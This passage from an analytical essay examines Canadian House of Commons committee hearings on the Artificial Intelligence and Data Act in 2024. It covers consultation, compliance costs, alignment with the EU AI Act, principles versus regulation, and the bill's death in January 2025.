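He meant the Online Streaming Act, which became law in April 2023. (Some witnesses at these hearings used "Bill C-11" for an earlier privacy bill with the same number.) The Online Streaming Act put services such as Netflix and YouTube under Canada's broadcasting regulator, which can require them to promote Canadian programs. The Conservatives had fought it as censorship, arguing that a government agency would influence what people see online. So Perkins was making an accusation with his question, though he left it to Curran to agree.

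The accusation doesn't fit AIDA very well. Nothing in the bill or the amendments concerned Canadian programs or gave the broadcasting regulator a role. A platform would have had to assess whether its ranking and moderation systems risked causing harm or biased output, and then reduce those risks. Still, the bill gave legitimate cause for worry. An industry department official would have judged the platform's efforts under regulations that nobody had written yet, and a company that faces a large fine for failing to reduce psychological harm has a reason to suppress lawful posts that upset people.

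Curran's "yes" adds little to the argument. Facebook and Instagram depend on ranking systems, so this class would have covered the core of Meta's business. Three percent of the company's 2023 revenue was about US$4 billion.

In November, Andrey had argued that AIDA should cover recommendation algorithms, which can amplify harmful material. He was "pleasantly surprised" that it might, because he feared that the government's promised online safety bill would stall or deal only with things like terrorist content and child sexual exploitation. For misinformation, he preferred "more speech" to censorship, with fact-checkers adding context and platforms labelling deepfakes.

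He also pointed out that automated filters aimed at Hamas were catching legitimate pro-Palestinian posts. Rules for content moderation can protect speech from such mistakes. European law, for example, lets users find out why a platform removed content and appeal the decision. AIDA gave users no such right of appeal.

Bengio was concerned about the content itself. On 5 February he told Ryan Turnbull that AI could imitate people's faces and voices and hold conversations that change a social media user's mind on political questions. He cited a survey of experts for the World Economic Forum, which is evidence that informed people are worried but does not measure how many minds have changed. The government introduced its Online Harms Act 19 days after Perkins's question to Curran. The bill did not cover disinformation, and it died in January 2025 along with Bill C-27.

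AIDA would not have done much about disinformation either, because of its definition of harm. A platform would have had to consider whether its feed might cause psychological harm to a user, but not whether it might damage an election. Cofone's amendment would have closed that gap, which would have made platforms answerable for more harms under the class that Perkins called a backdoor two days later. A carefully drafted law could have recognized group harm in hiring and privacy while keeping the government away from online speech, but Perkins did not tell either witness whether he wanted that.

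## What did he ask about the cost to business and whether the bill was ready to pass?

### Who the government had consulted

Perkins began his questions on 7 February 2024 by asking Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft whether the government had consulted them before it tabled the bill. All four said no, though Jeanette Patell of Google added "to my knowledge", according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Perkins called this "shocking" and said that the minister claimed 300 meetings about the bill, but that most were with academics and think tanks.

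He had that last part backwards. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, had analyzed the department's own list of meetings and sent the committee the results in December. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 107* (2024), from a week before Perkins's remark, Clement said the department had overwhelmingly met with business. He counted 223 meetings in total, 36 of them with American tech giants, but only nine with Canadian civil society organizations and none with groups representing workers, consumers, immigrants or Indigenous peoples. Clement wasn't neutral, since he had worked unpaid on a report about the bill for Jim Balsillie's Centre for Digital Rights, but anyone with the list could check his count.

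The large companies had also benefited from their meetings. Nicole Foster of Amazon Web Services told Perkins that one of the minister's amendments reflected her company's comments. The amendment separated the duties of AI developers from those of businesses that deploy AI. Perkins had a fair complaint about how the government drafted the bill, but these four witnesses had less reason to make it than almost anyone else. The journalist Erica Ifill had told the committee in December that the government held no public consultations when it wrote the bill.

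On 14 February Ryan Turnbull cited the department's 300 meetings and the committee's own to rebut people who said there had been no consultation. According to openparliament.ca, Brad Vis, a Conservative on the committee, objected that the witnesses had called the consultation insufficient, not absent. But some earlier witnesses had gone further, and Clement had called "the absence of any public consultation" the bill's most serious flaw. Turnbull's figures don't really answer Clement, who was complaining about who attended the meetings, not how many there were.

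### What the companies wanted, and what they said it would cost

Perkins asked each company which amendments it had proposed. Foster wanted a clearer line between high-impact and low-impact systems, and clearer criminal provisions. Rachel Curran of Meta wanted content moderation taken off the high-impact list, lighter duties for general-purpose systems, and limits on the commissioner's power to access company data remotely. Amanda Craig of Microsoft wanted duties that varied with risk, and wanted enforcement reconsidered, including the criminal penalties. Patell promised to send wording for amendments.

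Witnesses made most of their claims about cost in answers to other members. Foster told Jean-Denis Garon that some risk assessments cost millions of dollars, and that a very high-risk system would probably need an outside audit as well. She didn't say which assessments or who had paid for them. The amended bill did not itself require such an audit for high-impact systems.

Whether a few million dollars is a lot depends on the company. Jérémie Harris had estimated in December that the computing power to train GPT-4 cost between $40 million and $150 million, and said that anyone who could afford that could "afford a little auditing". A $3 million assessment would add between 2% and 7.5% to that cost, but it could put a start-up out of business.

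Curran called the compliance costs "incredibly high" but said Meta had the money to meet them, and that the damage would fall on Canada's own AI industry. She said "maybe" some products would not launch in Canada. It suits a large company to object on behalf of small ones, but the objection could still be right. Jean-François Gagné, who founded the Montreal company Element AI, had less to gain from making it. He told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in December that vague rules drive investment away, because a digital business can easily train its models in another country. Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, replied that the minister's seven classes were reasonably specific.

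Craig's examples were weaker. She said AIDA applied the same rules to AI that approves mortgages as to AI that plans delivery routes, and the same requirements to a restaurant chain's inventory software as to facial recognition. Under the amendments, mortgage approval and most facial recognition were high-impact, but route planning and inventory software were neither high-impact nor general-purpose, so she made the same mistake as Perkins did with his shellfish sorter. Foster's example of autocorrect on a police officer's traffic ticket was better, because the police class was worded so loosely that a cautious lawyer might well have worried about it.

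The companies were also unreliable on penalties. Vis asked whether they knew of any other AI law with a fine of 5% of global revenue, and none did. Two months earlier, negotiators had agreed on a version of the European Union's AI Act that allowed fines of up to 7% for the uses it banned, so Canada's maximum was not the highest. The European fines were administrative, however, so the complaint about criminal penalties still holds.

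Business size also came up in discussion of the bill's privacy half. Avi Goldfarb, a University of Toronto marketing professor, warned that stricter privacy rules would mean less innovation from start-ups, while the big companies would "be fine". But when the Conservative member Ryan Williams suggested exempting small businesses from filing requirements, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain opposed basing obligations on the number of employees. Guilmain thought they should depend on the sensitivity and volume of the data, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #98 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

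On 12 December, Diane Poitras, Quebec's privacy regulator, gave an example that supports Guilmain. She said the facial recognition company Clearview AI was very small when it began using large amounts of sensitive personal information. Her British Columbia counterpart, Michael McEvoy, said his office would not expect the same paperwork from a corner store as from a corporation with thousands of employees (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence Number 104*, 2023). He also doubted that many of the new rules would surprise businesses, since those operating in Quebec or Europe already had to follow similar ones. Perkins asked nothing about the bill that day and saved his questions for the second half of the meeting, which was on the federal technology fund.

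### "Are we too early?"

Several of the companies had asked for an "interoperable" Canadian law, meaning that a business could comply in Canada without starting from scratch. Perkins asked how that was possible "when other countries don't have legislation on this".

Perkins was technically right about the EU, because the European Parliament did not pass the AI Act until March 2024 and it took effect in August. But the governments of the EU's member states had unanimously approved the final text on 2 February. On 5 February Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the text had come out the week before and ran to 300 pages. So when Perkins spoke, there was a finished text to align with, and Craig had just cited a law firm's list of 11 ways in which AIDA went further. China's binding rules on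 generative AI had been in force since August 2023, and Wyatt Tessari L'Allié had told Perkins nine days earlier that China was ahead of Canada on regulation.

None of the companies corrected Perkins. Curran called it "a really good question" and later said that the European act lacked the support of countries like France, which had voted for it five days before.

Régis had identified a harder problem with aligning the Canadian bill with the European law, which sorted systems by risk rather than impact. She said that more thought was needed on how the two would work together. The difference could matter to a company whose product was in the top category under one but not the other.

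Curran told Perkins that the original bill would have been easy to align because it was a high-level framework, and Canada could have settled the details in regulations once other countries had decided. She said the minister's amendments would "box Canada into" positions on questions still under international discussion.

Perkins said "Right", then objected that the original bill left everything to regulation, which is the opposite of the complaint he was answering. Writing more into an AI law, rather than leaving it to regulations, gives Parliament more control but makes the law harder to adjust to match other countries. Meta had its own reason to prefer the vaguer original bill, which named neither content moderation nor general-purpose systems.

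Foster suggested avoiding the problem by having the law refer to international technical standards instead of inventing Canadian ones. Perkins asked, "Are we too early?" She said Canada could create the framework now and refer to the standards as they developed, and she expected a number of them within months. But when Turnbull later asked about a threshold for harm, she said trying to cover every use of AI in one law was "a bit of a fool's errand". She preferred to start with existing regulators, such as those for health and finance, as the United Kingdom was doing, and to legislate for the gaps afterwards.

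By the end of the meeting, Garon was suspicious of the companies, which had said that Canada needed regulation, that this bill was inadequate, and that the government should amend other laws. He counted seven statutes or areas of law that had come up, and said changing them all would take endless legislative work. He asked whether the companies' position was "a rather clever way" of saying they wanted no regulation, which Foster denied. Garon then asked each company for a list of every statute it wanted changed. Foster said this would be "a significant undertaking".

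### An imperfect law or none

Two days earlier, Perkins had argued with Yoshua Bengio, who had no product to sell, about whether the bill was ready. Bengio told the committee that an imperfect law was better than no law or one delayed too long, provided that the government could adapt the regulations later. He said that big advances in AI were likely and nobody knew when they would come. Even under the current plan, nobody could enforce the rules for about two years.

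Perkins replied that he never liked passing an imperfect bill, "especially one as important as this". He saw no merit in being able to say that Canada was first. He also said that mistakes last because Parliament takes five to ten years to revisit a law after passing it.

His estimate was reasonable for privacy law. Parliament passed the federal private-sector privacy act in 2000 and was still trying to replace it in 2024. Vis had said in December that British Columbia's act had not been updated since 2003. But Jennifer Quaid, a competition law expert at the University of Ottawa, had told the committee that changes to competition law were moving "at lightning speed" while the AI bill stalled. Parliament amended the Competition Act in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Quaid disliked using budget bills for this, but the amendments show that Parliament can return to a law quickly when the government makes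 it a priority.

Another simple remedy for a slow Parliament is to write a review deadline into the law. On 31 January, Clement had asked for a mandatory review cycle, with any changes based on evidence and public consultation. He would have preferred to send AIDA back for redrafting, but asked for the review in case the committee went ahead. Perkins didn't raise the idea with Bengio.

The bigger weakness in Perkins's argument is that if Parliament takes five to ten years to return to a law it has passed, it may take just as long to return to a bill it has dropped. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party made roughly this point on 7 February, when he said that having no legislation could mean waiting "upwards of five years". Perkins's objection was a good reason to fix the bill in committee, where he had a vote, but a much weaker reason to let it fail.

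On 14 February Perkins said to Balsillie, "So there's no advantage to being first on this." Balsillie said there wasn't, "not if the legislation is wrong". That is true, but it would be just as true of passing a flawed law later. The EU was by then about to finish its law well ahead of Canada anyway. The committee had to weigh the harm of a flawed law against the harm of several more years without one, and Balsillie's answer doesn't help with that.

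### The blank cheque and the missing principles

Perkins also told Bengio that he did not want to give the department "a blank cheque" to develop the rules without coming back to Parliament. He compared the bill to the Canada Health Act, which sets out five principles for public health insurance: public administration, comprehensiveness, universality, portability and accessibility. He asked the witnesses which three, four or five principles should govern AI, and offered transparency as an example.

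Elissa Strome, who was first to answer, said there was broad international agreement on what responsible AI required. She named four principles:

- fairness, so that AI treats people equitably and without discrimination;
- accountability of systems and their developers for the effects of the technology;
- transparency, so that people can question how a system reaches its recommendations;
- privacy.

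Bengio's later addition was the prevention of major harm.

A list like Strome's is easy to agree on because it is so general. A bank can't work out from the word "fairness" how many more creditworthy applicants its software may wrongly reject from one group than from another. The Canada Health Act's principles are useful because the Act defines each of them and Ottawa can withhold money from a province that breaks one. Perkins didn't say what would happen to a company that broke an AI principle. He also wanted the principles to cover all AI, which would include the shellfish sorter. That is odd given his complaint that the bill was too broad.

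Still, he was right that AIDA contained no such list. Clement agreed, and told the committee that Champagne was wrong to call the bill a framework based on principles. The minister's amendments turned some similar ideas into duties, but only for particular kinds of system.

"Blank cheque" was a fair description of the 2022 bill, but less so once the minister's amendments listed the high-impact uses. Regulations would still have decided a great deal, and Parliament does not normally vote on regulations. A joint committee of both houses can object to one, but mainly on legal rather than policy grounds.

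Bengio wanted to leave the detail to a regulator. At the end of the meeting, he said that each witness had little things they would like to see in the law, but that the technology and its misuse would keep changing and only a regulator could adapt fast enough. He called a "principle-based approach" the only viable way to protect the public.

Perkins and Bengio agreed about principles, and were closer on oversight than their exchange suggests. When Williams asked about the commissioner, Bengio said the regulator should not sit under a single ministry, because the industry department's mission was economic growth and AI also raised questions of harm and national security. An independent regulator would have dealt with some of what worried Perkins. Masse also suggested that a joint committee of the House and Senate oversee AI regularly. Three of the four witnesses liked the idea, and Bengio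 said he wasn't enough of a legal scholar to judge.

Bengio had the better argument about how much detail to put in the statute. By Perkins's own estimate, Parliament takes five to ten years to revisit a law, which is too slow for technical rules on AI. Perkins was more convincing about who would be writing those rules.

### What happened to the bill

The industry committee (INDU) began clause-by-clause review in spring 2024. Apart from the chair, who votes only to break a tie, it had five Liberals, four Conservatives, one Bloc Québécois member and one New Democrat. Perkins and his Conservative colleagues could outvote the government if both other parties joined them, but they could not block anything alone. He therefore had a real chance to add principles or a review date to the bill. The committee held its last meeting on the bill in September without finishing its review, and the House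 never voted on an amended text.

The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session. The bill had been in Parliament for two and a half years, and nobody had decided that it was too flawed to pass.

INDU began a new study of AI in 2026, after Perkins lost his seat. As of December 2026, nearly three years after his exchange with Bengio, Canada still appears to have no general AI law in force.

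His estimate of five to ten years was never tested, because Parliament passed no law to return to. But the better bill that would have justified waiting had not arrived either. On Bengio's timetable, if AIDA had become law in the summer of 2024, its regulations would have been ready around the summer of 2026. The registry he wanted would have started immediately and covered those two years, when AI improved very quickly. This supports Bengio's position, but only if the government would have accepted his registry and kept to its schedule.

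Europe's experience is some evidence of what would have happened. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Perkins's question about being too early was therefore sensible, and Foster had been too optimistic about standards. But the Commission took 15 months to propose changes, rather than five years.

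Without AIDA, Canada was left with its existing laws and a voluntary code on generative AI that the government had announced in 2023. On 7 February, Turnbull asked the four companies whether they had adopted the code, and none had. Curran said Meta had asked to join and had been told it was only for Canadian companies.
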